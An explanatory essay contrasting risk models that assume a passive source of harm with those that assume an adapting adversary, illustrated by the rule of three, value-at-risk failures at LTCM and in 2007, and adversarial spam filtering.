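# Peacetime and wartime risk models: what changes when an adversary adapts

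## How risk models use past frequencies, and why an opponent upsets them

Risk analysis is the study of what might go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Insurers, engineers, doctors and governments often estimate risk by counting how often a harm has occurred and assuming it will continue at about that rate. This method works well for fires, floods and worn-out machinery, but it is less reliable when the harm comes from people who can study the defence and choose a way round it, such as terrorists, spammers and people who try to misuse AI systems.

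A peacetime model is a risk model that assumes that the source of harm does not respond to the model or to the defences built on it. A wartime model assumes an opponent who observes, learns and picks the action that suits him given the defence. These informal labels describe a model's assumptions and have nothing to do with actual war. A wartime model may concern an email filter, and an army on campaign still needs peacetime models for the wear on its lorries.

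### From a record of events to a rate

In *Operational Research*, Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023) describe risk assessment as first identifying what might go wrong, then estimating how often and how badly. Suppose a town has 300 years of records, with a damaging flood in 12 of those years. The rate is 12/300, or 4% a year. If a flood costs £5 million on average, the expected loss is £200,000 a year, and an insurer can set a premium somewhat above that.

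The forecast depends on the often unstated assumption that future years will behave like the years on record. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, meaning that a flood this year doesn't change the chance of one next year, and that every year carries the same chance. If both conditions hold, the observed rate approaches the true rate as the record grows, and a record four times as long halves the margin of error.

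Some harms are too rare for a record of this kind, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which multiplies the probabilities of events along a chain by their consequences. If a plant's main pump fails in one year out of 100, and the backup then fails to start one time in 50, the plant loses its cooling about once in 5,000 years. The failure rates for each pump come from maintenance logs, so the estimate still depends on past frequencies. Even without an enemy, one flood could disable both pumps, so a careful engineer asks how often the backup fails when the main pump has already failed. A saboteur would disable both pumps on purpose, and no maintenance log shows how often he will come.

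### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose a system has completed 3,000 trials without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the usual way to estimate an upper limit to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. Under the "rule of three", after n trials with no event, one can be 95% confident that the chance of the event is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

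If each trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. Because the trials are independent and all have the same p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the largest p that would still produce an unbroken run at least 5% of the time, so it satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95% of such series would include at least one failure.

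Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series contained a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bounds on the injury rate ranged from four in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series, and a bound of 12 in 100 does not show that an operation is safe. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that a side effect nobody observed in a small trial can be listed as more common than it really is, because the rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it.

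An attacker who keeps trying can become likely to succeed even if each try has only a small chance of success. If each independent try has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1% after ten tries, 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 95% after 3,000. Limiting the number of tries is therefore a defence in itself, as when a bank locks an account after repeated failed logins.

The 63% treats the upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the trials, as the true rate, so a defender's best guess should be lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper 95% bound, which analysts adopt out of caution, can mislead when they use it in further calculations. Analysts can instead start with a "prior", a spread of belief over all possible rates, and update it on the trials. An analyst who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally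 likely will, after 3,000 trials without a success, put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 at 25%. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral starting point, gives about 13%.

All these figures still assume that the attacker's attempts resemble the trials, but he has no reason to act that way. Suppose a keypad has one working code in a million. Guests who enter six random digits 3,000 times will almost certainly fail to open the door, and the rule of three correctly bounds the success rate for guests like them. A thief who has watched the owner enter the code opens the door on his first try. The trials measured how often people guess the code by chance, which has little to do with how hard it is to find out. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that happens by accident once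 in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that cause it.

### Drift, response and attack

Past frequencies can also become outdated without an adversary, when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives a pandemic and a financial crisis as examples. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds the ageing of a population, which alters the data whether or not anyone has deployed a model. This kind of change, called drift, means that the trials are no longer identically distributed. The analyst can correct for it fairly simply by gathering newer data, giving the old data less weight and fitting the model again. The correction may come late, but the population will not start ageing differently in response to it.

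People can also respond to a model without hostility. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. He thought this set social forecasts apart from forecasts of natural events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the modern study of this problem back to him. They point out that the standard formulation of machine learning excludes the problem by assuming that a model's predictions do not affect the process that generates the data.

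*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends a small country road as the fastest way home after a concert. So many drivers take the road that it jams, though none of them set out to fool the system. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

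Accurate prediction can still be possible when people respond to forecasts in this way, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument. Let ŷ be a published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, so that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ), which means it comes true even after everyone has read it.

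Retraining has a similar guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if a model's owner repeatedly refits it to the data that resulted from using its previous version, the model converges to a stable point, provided that the data shift little enough in response, specifically that ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the model's loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is one half, five rounds leave at most 1/32 of the original distance. The stable model may not be the best one available, because the data that result from using it do not show how well another model would have performed.

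An adaptive adversary, an opponent who changes his method in response to the defence, gives no such assurance. Suppose that a guard publishes the probability ŷ that a thief will come to the north gate, then watches whichever gate is likelier. The thief reads the forecast and goes south if ŷ is above one half, or north if it is below. R, the actual probability that he goes north, therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, and the proof from 1954 no longer applies. Only a forecast of exactly one half can be accurate, because the thief then has no reason to prefer either gate, but that forecast doesn't help the guard choose where to stand.

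These kinds of change overlap. A loan applicant who rearranges his payments to please the bank's model wants a loan and has no hostility toward the bank, but he benefits if the model's prediction about him is wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues go further and treat adversarial attacks on machine learning as a case of performative prediction. The kinds of change can also occur together. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that shift in realistic settings rarely comes from the model alone, and combines the two sources with a weight that runs from 0, where all the change is a response to the model, to 1, where all of it comes from outside.

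Two questions are enough to classify most cases. The first is whether the change would have happened if nobody had deployed the model. If so, it is drift. If not, the second question is whether the person responding to the model gains from its mistakes. The driver stuck on the country road loses by them, so refitting the model helps both him and the model's owner. A forger or a spammer gains from them, and studies each refitted model to find a way past it.

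### Noise and forgers: safety against security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses a standard engineering example to separate safety from security. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To guard against garbling, she attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message goes undetected about once in 4.3 billion times.

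If Eve intercepts the message, she can replace it with her own version, run the public formula on that and attach the result, and Bob's check will pass every time. The figure of one in 4.3 billion applies only to noise. To protect against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob share. Without the key, Eve has no practical way to compute the matching code for an altered message.

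Security engineers call Bob's predicament "programming Satan's computer". Anderson and Needham's paper *Programming Satan's Computer* is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding faults in well-known ones years after publication, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. The opponent in effect produces wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", on which a program has to cope only with random errors and mistakes.

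Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety concerning unintended harm and security concerning deliberate attack. Qi and colleagues instead distinguish them by what needs protecting, so that safety protects the outside world from the system and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Others count malicious use under safety. The choice of a risk model depends on intent, and the two papers agree on that point.

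Accident analysts usually minimise the average loss over a fixed distribution of cases. Security analysts instead minimise the largest loss an opponent can cause, which is a "minimax" problem. This calculation does not use the probability of each case, because the opponent chooses the case.

Rates can still be useful in security. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* explored an analogy between security breaches and system failures, aiming to measure security much as engineers measure reliability, but it called the work tentative and listed open questions that had to be answered first. Judging defences by the worst case also has drawbacks. Qi and colleagues observe that security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it, even though it may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm.

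### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts who deal with deliberate attacks often define risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. With a threat of 10% a year, a vulnerability of 50% and a loss of £100 million, the risk is £5 million a year. Experts dispute whether the three can be multiplied when terrorists choose the target, but the terms are widely used. The US National Academies' report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) groups American agencies' methods under these three headings and a fourth, strategy.

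Threat has two parts. Capability is what an actor could do with his skills, resources and access, and intention is what he wants and plans to do. Intelligence services have misjudged both.

The formula is easy to apply to earthquakes. Seismologists can estimate the threat from records of past tremors, and stronger walls reduce vulnerability without changing the threat, so halving the vulnerability halves the risk. A terrorist, however, may respond to stronger walls by choosing another building or a different weapon, so analysts have to estimate the threat again once the walls are up. The National Academies therefore ask analysts to trace such dependencies, and note that reducing American vulnerabilities can affect what adversaries do. They also accept probabilities based on observed frequencies where the data exist. There are almost no such data for nuclear terrorism, so analysts have to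 rely on expert opinion, models and evidence from similar situations.

A peacetime model suits earthquakes and equipment failure better than a wartime model does. An engineer who assumed that every bolt would break at the moment of greatest harm could not build a bridge at a sensible price. She does not need that assumption, because bolt failures are not coordinated and there is a long record of them. Many systems need both kinds of model. An airline can estimate from its maintenance records how often an engine will fail in flight, but how often passengers will try to bring a bomb aboard depends partly on what they have learned about the screening.

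## Value at risk in the market crises of 1998 and 2007

Banks and investment funds usually measure how much they could lose on their assets with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $2 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $2 million on only one trading day in 100. Analysts estimate VaR from past prices, but many traders buy and sell according to their VaR, and their trades change the prices that the model measures, mostly without any intent to defeat it.

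### From a standard deviation to a forced sale

The simplest VaR calculation assumes that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. RiskMetrics, the 1996 manual that became the standard treatment of VaR, made this assumption as a first approximation, according to *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021). The standard deviation, or "sigma", measures how widely returns spread around their average, which traders call volatility. On a normal curve, 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A $100 million position with an average daily return near zero and a daily standard deviation of 1% therefore has a 99% one-day VaR of 2.33 × 1% × $100 million, or $2.33 million.

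If volatility triples to 3%, VaR triples to about $7 million. A bank that keeps using the old estimate of $2.33 million will lose more than that on about 22% of days instead of 1%.

Suppose the bank's managers allow this position a VaR of at most $3 million. At 3% volatility, the largest position within the limit is $3 million / (2.33 × 3%), or $43 million, so the trader has to sell $57 million. One such sale hardly affects the price in a large market, but if many banks hold the same asset under similar limits, they all sell at once and the price falls further. The fall raises measured volatility again. At 4%, the largest position within the limit is $32 million, so the trader has to sell another $11 million.

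Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly sales affect volatility. For small changes, a 10% rise in volatility forces a sale of about 10% of the position. If each 1% sold raises volatility by another 0.5%, the successive rises are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%. If each 1% sold raises volatility by 1% or more, the rises don't shrink, and the selling continues until new buyers arrive or someone suspends the limits.

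*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2001) reports that the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40 in the Russian crisis of 1998, breaching many risk limits. A bank already at its limit would have had to sell 60% of its holding in such an asset.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. It began trading in 1994 under the bond trader John Meriwether, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices. It bought the cheaper asset and borrowed and sold the more expensive one, expecting the gap to close. For instance, Royal Dutch and Shell split the profits of a single oil group 60 to 40, but Royal Dutch shares traded at a premium of about 8% in 1997, so LTCM bet that the premium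 would shrink.

Such gaps earn little on each dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the main American financial authorities, reported in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund had more than $125 billion in assets. That was more than 25 times its capital of $4.8 billion at the start of 1998, so a 4% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the capital. The ratio was close to that of the five biggest investment banks, which averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998.

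MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* shows, from interviews with LTCM's managers and their rivals, that the managers knew their risk model was an approximation. They spread the fund's money across many countries and kinds of asset, and in five years of data the correlations between its positions were 0.1 or less. A correlation of 0 means that two positions move independently, and 1 means that they move in step. To be safe, the managers assumed correlations of about 0.3 in their analyses. In the crisis the correlations rose to around 0.7.

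A rise in correlations greatly increases the risk of a diversified fund. If a fund holds n positions, each with standard deviation s and the same correlation ρ with every other, the fund's standard deviation is s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). For 20 positions with a standard deviation of $10 million each, the total is $76 million at a correlation of 0.1, $116 million at 0.3 and $169 million at 0.7, even before any single position becomes more volatile.

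On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its rouble debt. Investors worldwide moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones LTCM had borrowed and sold. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion, or 44% of its remaining capital, in August as a whole.

MacKenzie argues that imitation made the losses much worse. LTCM's returns of about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996 had led banks and other funds to copy its trades, so they all held much of the same portfolio. When the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk in July 1998 and sold the desk's holdings quickly, everyone with similar positions lost money. After the Russian default, more holders sold because their managers were frightened, their investors might withdraw, or they had hit their VaR limits. The Royal Dutch premium rose above 17%, although nothing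 had changed in how the two companies split their profits. The premium disappeared in 2001, too late for LTCM to benefit.

The fund's partners had a reason to prefer this account to one that blamed their judgement. But Costas Kaplanis, who ran arbitrage at Salomon and lost money in the same trades, described the same chain of sales. The Working Group also concluded that LTCM's models had underestimated how much the fund's own positions affected markets.

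### The losses of August 2007

Nine years later, a similar chain of sales seems to have hit funds that chose shares by computer. These funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, which was supposed to protect them from market-wide movements. Several of them suffered unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August 2007, although the main share and bond markets moved relatively little on the first two bad days, 7 and 8 August. By the following week, the press was reporting that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

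In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' books, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The simulation reproduced the August losses. From this and other indirect evidence, they inferred that one or more large funds had sold their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash for losses on mortgages. Those sales hurt other funds that had used similar methods to build similar portfolios. The other funds then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses and made them miss part of the rebound on 10 August.

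That rebound supports the explanation, because prices that fall under forced selling tend to recover when the selling stops. Khandani and Lo still called their hypotheses tentative. In a 2011 follow-up, they used transactions data and found evidence of a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They also gave a second cause: from 8 August, the dealers who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew their capital.

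### Why 25 standard deviations discredits the model

Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, attributed the losses at one of the bank's funds to "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if daily losses followed a normal distribution. A 5-sigma loss would occur about once in 14,000 years. The expected wait for an 8-sigma loss would be far longer than the age of the universe, and a 25-sigma loss would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. They compared the odds of a 25-sigma loss to those of winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

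At least two LTCM partners called their own loss a "10 sigma" event, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, to show that such a loss points to a wrong model rather than bad luck. Suppose an analyst starts out a million times more confident in the normal model than in an alternative that gives such a loss a one-in-a-million chance. The normal model gives it a chance of about 8 in 10²⁴, so after a single such loss, the odds are more than 100 billion to one against the normal model.

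Those who blame bad luck can answer that real losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme days are much more common than on a normal curve. Dowd and colleagues too quickly dismissed this as irrelevant, arguing that the event would be practically impossible even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely. Some fat-tailed distributions raise the odds by far more than that. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard textbook example, a 25-sigma daily loss occurs about once in 300 years. Two in a row would still occur only once in some 20 million years if the days were independent.

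The more likely explanation is that the days were not independent and the standard deviation was out of date. If volatility had risen tenfold since the period the bank used to estimate it, Viniar's "25-sigma" loss was really a 2.5-sigma loss, which happens about once in 160 days.

### Risk that the participants produce

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that models fail in this way because market risk is endogenous, meaning that the participants' own reactions produce it. Risk managers who use VaR often treat the market like the weather, assuming that traders are so numerous and different that their actions cancel out. This is roughly true on quiet days, when some sell while others buy, but in a crisis most want to sell the same things. In *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (2024), Danielsson attributes the change to banks that stop pursuing profit and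 try to survive, an instinct he considers too natural for regulation to remove.

His case also draws on "portfolio insurance", a method many institutions used before the crash of October 1987 to limit losses by selling share futures as prices fell. It worked while few institutions needed it, but in the crash they all tried to sell at once, and the futures market stopped functioning properly.

In 1976 Robert Lucas published a broader version of this argument, which economists call the Lucas critique. He objected to forecasting the effects of a new policy from relationships observed under an old one, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. For example, past data seemed to show that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they raised wages and prices to match, and the gain in employment disappeared. Danielsson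 compares risk models to the economic models that failed in this way in the 1970s, because both assume that behaviour stays the same after people start using the model.

### What value at risk can still do

VaR remains useful on ordinary days. It expresses the risk of bonds, shares and currencies in one unit, so a bank's managers can give each trading desk a limit without supervising every trade. They can also check the model by counting the days when losses exceed VaR. For a 99% VaR, this should happen on two or three of every 250 trading days, and many more suggest a faulty model. By a similar comparison of predictions with results, LTCM's own model was cautious before 1998, with a predicted annual volatility of 14.5% against an actual 11%.

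Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates are rough even in normal use. In *The myth of the riskometer* (2009), Danielsson called forecasting VaR for IBM shares perhaps the easiest exercise in risk modelling, and found the forecasts accurate only to within about 30%.

VaR also doesn't measure how large losses beyond the threshold may be, and a trader can exploit this. Suppose he sells insurance against an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening on any day and would cost the bank $50 million. The 99% VaR can exclude that loss, while the premiums count as profit. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, includes the loss. If the average covers the worst 2.5% of days, the event accounts for a fifth of them and adds about $10 million to the average.

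In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for international banks, began allowing banks to use their own VaR models to calculate capital against trading losses. Its newer standard replaces VaR with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases and requires banks to calibrate it to a period of market stress. Banks still use VaR to compare their forecasts with actual results. If returns on the $100 million position are normally distributed, expected shortfall is $2.34 million and VaR is $2.33 million, so the switch between measures matters mainly when tails are fat.

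Danielsson objects that neither measure is informative about crises, because expected shortfall concerns one day in 40 and VaR one in 100, while a crisis is more like one in 1,000. Software will still produce a figure for such rare days, which VoxEU's *When risk models hallucinate* likens to a chatbot's invented answers. For the $100 million position, the normal formula gives a daily loss of about $4.5 million, or 4.5%, once in 1,000 years. In Danielsson's data for the 1990s, the S&P 500 share index fell 7.1% on one day, although its daily standard deviation, 0.9%, was slightly lower than the position's.

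In a stress test, a bank or its supervisor supposes a severe event, such as a market crash or a government default, and works out what the bank would lose, without estimating how likely the event is. LTCM ran such tests for a stock market crash, an Italian default and a failure of European monetary union. But it assumed that if price gaps widened, other investors would trade to narrow them, and in August 1998 they sold instead. A stress test therefore has to include what other holders of the same assets will do.

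These worries persist. Around the start of Donald Trump's second term, *During Trump turbulence, value-at-risk may go pop* reported that bankers feared models fitted to the previous year's calm markets were unready for volatility. Danielsson warned on his website, Models and Risk, in January 2025 that risk forecasts can create a false sense of security. According to another column on the site, AI could make financial crises faster and more vicious, and emergency lending facilities should open automatically.

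### Who gained from LTCM's losses

Most of those who sold in 1998 and 2007 lost money by selling and would have preferred calmer markets. LTCM came closer to facing an opponent in September 1998. On 2 September Meriwether wrote privately to the fund's investors about its August losses, and within minutes the letter was on the internet. Traders marked down whatever they thought LTCM owned. Its hurricane bonds, which pay out according to storm damage, fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

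LTCM's trading partners also had a reason to value its contracts unfavourably, because the fund had to hand over collateral whenever prices moved against it, and they could keep that collateral if it went bankrupt. With almost no trading in the market, they could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and they chose ones that hurt LTCM. MacKenzie reports that this cost the fund around $1 billion on share-index options alone, nearly half of its September losses. Dealers in Chicago also seem to have guessed when LTCM's broker was about to buy bond futures for it, and bought a minute or two earlier.

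These firms learned the fund's positions and profited from its weakness, as an adaptive adversary would. But they had not set out to defeat its risk model and did not want the fund to collapse. LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion in total. On 23 September, at a meeting hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 firms agreed to rescue the fund and put in about $3.6 billion for a 90% stake.

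## Spam filters and senders who rewrite their messages

People who send junk email, or spam, try to defeat the model that screens their messages, unlike LTCM's trading partners, who took advantage of the fund's weakness without trying to defeat its risk model. A spam filter uses past mail to estimate how likely a new message is to be unwanted, and senders rewrite their messages to lower that estimate. Email has remained usable through more than 20 years of this contest.

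### How a statistical filter scores a message

The first filters looked for words and phrases that programmers had picked by hand. Graham (2002) reported in *A Plan for Spam* that the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his genuine mail. He spent about six months writing such rules and found that the stricter he made them, the more genuine mail they flagged. He then tried a statistical approach, which his essay made widely known.

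His filter started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones. It counted how often each word appeared in each set and used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. A word found only in spam got 0.99, and a word found only in genuine mail got 0.01. To judge a new message, the filter took the 15 words with probabilities furthest from 0.5, combined those probabilities with Bayes' rule and blocked the message if the result was above 0.9.

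Combining probabilities this way is equivalent to adding weights. If a word's probability is p, its weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive for suspicious words and negative for innocent ones. Graham's cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to a total weight of about 2.2.

Suppose a simpler filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total is 2.0 or more. A message with two suspicious words, weighing 2.0 and 1.5, scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. The sender then adds four innocent words, such as "meeting" and "Thursday", which weigh −0.5 each. The total falls to 1.5, so the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

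Mild padding like this works less well against Graham's filter, which counts only the 15 most telling words. But one spam got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other programming terms that were common in his mail. He pointed out that it probably wouldn't have passed the filter of someone in another line of work. He therefore wanted each user's filter to be trained on that user's own mail, so that a sender who had tuned a message to one filter could not count on passing another.

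### Retraining and the sender's reply

When a spam message gets through, the user can mark it as spam and the filter can update its word counts. Suppose "meeting" used to appear in 10% of genuine messages and 6% of spam, which gives it a weight of ln(6/10), or about −0.5. Once senders have padded so much spam with it that it appears in 10% of spam too, its weight rises to zero. If the same happens to the other three padding words, the message scores 3.5 again and the filter blocks it. But the retrained filter also blocks genuine messages with the same six words, which it used to let through.

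The sender can respond by using four new innocent words or by misspelling the suspicious ones. *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes how senders responded to early keyword filters with spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Graham's filter gave any word it had no data on a probability of 0.4, or a weight of about −0.4. Misspelling the worse of the two suspicious words would therefore cut the score from 3.5 to 1.1.

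That trick soon stops working, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in genuine mail. Once the filter is retrained, the misspelling can weigh as much as 4.6, more than twice the weight of the word it replaced. Graham compared most earlier defences to pesticides that breed resistant insects, and was more hopeful about filters that change along with the spam.

Retraining corrects the filter only after the sender has changed his messages, so he still moves first each time. It handles his response to the filter as if it were drift, meaning change that would have happened anyway.

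### A filter that allows for the sender's reply

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the sender. The owner loses a little when a spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a genuine message. The sender gains when his spam gets through, but each change he makes to it reduces that gain, and he can't change it so much that it no longer sells his product.

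The sender's best response is the set of changes that gets the message past the filter and leaves him the largest net gain, as long as that gain is positive. In the experiments, a spam that got through was worth 20 units to the sender, and in the simplest version each added word subtracted one unit. The sender in the earlier example would therefore net 16 units by adding his four words. If he needed 25 words, adding them would leave him 5 units worse off, so he would send the message unaltered and let the filter block it.

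Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that calculates which original spams a sender would have turned into the message it received. It adds up their probabilities and compares the total with the probability that the message is genuine. A message with just enough innocent words to pass the ordinary filter therefore becomes suspicious.

They tested both filters on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. When the senders changed nothing, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams. The table shows how many spams were missed when the senders responded, in the version where blocking a genuine message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam.

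| Sender's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that allows for the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, up to 200 characters in all | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam past the ordinary filter, while the new filter did about as well as if the senders had done nothing. It also blocked slightly fewer genuine messages. A sender who can easily disguise a spam has no reason to send it undisguised, so the new filter treats a message as genuine if it looks blatantly like spam but would have been easy to disguise. A sender who was lazy, or who had guessed how the filter worked, could therefore get such a spam through by not disguising it.

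The results therefore depend on the assumption that the filter's owner knows the sender's costs and method. In the model, the sender knows the ordinary filter's weights exactly and doesn't suspect that the owner has replaced it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of the filter. But they also showed that, even without perfect knowledge, attackers can efficiently learn enough to evade a filter that adds up weights. A sender could, for example, email a blocked message to his own account, deleting words one at a time until it arrived.

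The defender's ignorance of the attacker is harder to fix. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, suggest that the defender assign probabilities to what the attacker wants, what he can do and how he reasons. She then simulates many possible attackers, works out each one's best attack against a given defence, and counts how often each attack comes up. She can use these frequencies to compare defences by their expected results. She no longer needs to know the attacker's costs exactly, but she still has to judge which costs are plausible.

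Dalvi and colleagues also let the filter and the senders adjust to each other over many rounds. When senders could only add words, the contest never settled. Senders padded their spam with the most innocent words available, retraining made those words suspicious, and senders dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, so senders went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but in every round the filter that accounted for the sender's changes did much better than the ordinary one.

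### When retraining settles on a bad model

Performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers spam filters, endogenous risk in financial markets, navigation systems and bank loans. Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the data that arrive once the model is in use. The owner wants the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ), but changing θ also changes D(θ).

A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. A model is optimal if no other model would do better once people had responded to whichever model was in use. A stable model can be far from optimal, as an invented example with two spam filters shows.

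Suppose the lenient filter lets through 20% of spam and blocks no genuine mail. The strict one lets through 10% of spam but blocks one genuine message a day, which the owner considers as bad as receiving 12 spams. While the lenient filter is in use, spammers send 100 spams a day and 20 get through, for a loss of 20. On the same mail, the strict filter would let through 10 spams and block the genuine message, for a loss of 10 + 12 = 22. Retraining on this mail therefore always selects the lenient filter, which makes it stable.

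But suppose that under the strict filter most senders would find spam unprofitable and give up, leaving 20 spams a day. Two would get through and the total loss would be 14, so the strict filter would be the better choice. The owner can't learn this from the mail that arrives under the lenient filter. Once the strict filter was in place, so little spam would arrive that the lenient filter's loss would appear to be only 4. An owner who retrained on that evidence would switch back, and the spam would return.

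Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to change it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that a stable model can be the worst one available, even when people respond weakly enough that retraining is certain to converge. In one version of their example, the model is a single number θ, and its loss after people respond is −θ²/4, which is highest when θ is zero. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model moves steadily towards zero, the worst setting.

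Retraining may never settle if people respond abruptly, like the thief who reads the guard's forecast and picks the other gate. In Perdomo and colleagues' version of that case, retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each as wrong as possible. Always predicting one half would give a quarter of the squared error.

More computing power may not be enough to find a stable model when people respond too strongly for the convergence guarantee to hold. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that only slightly past that limit, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient general method exists for finding a Nash equilibrium. The paper's result concerns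 the hardest cases, so a particular mail filter may be much easier to stabilise.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how each model will change the data, then choosing the one that performs best after that change. The filter from 2004 did this by calculating the sender's best reply from his costs. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction usually assumes that responses are smooth instead of modelling what people want. This assumption fits borrowers who adjust their finances a little when a bank adjusts its model, but it fits spammers less well, because a small change in a filter can make a whole method useless and lead them to switch to another.

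### Why email survived, and why other targets might not

Mail filters get feedback quickly because a user can tell at a glance that a message is spam and give the filter a new example with one click. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* describes a filter on one person's mailbox that, through ordinary use, reached 95% accuracy within a day of installation, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months.

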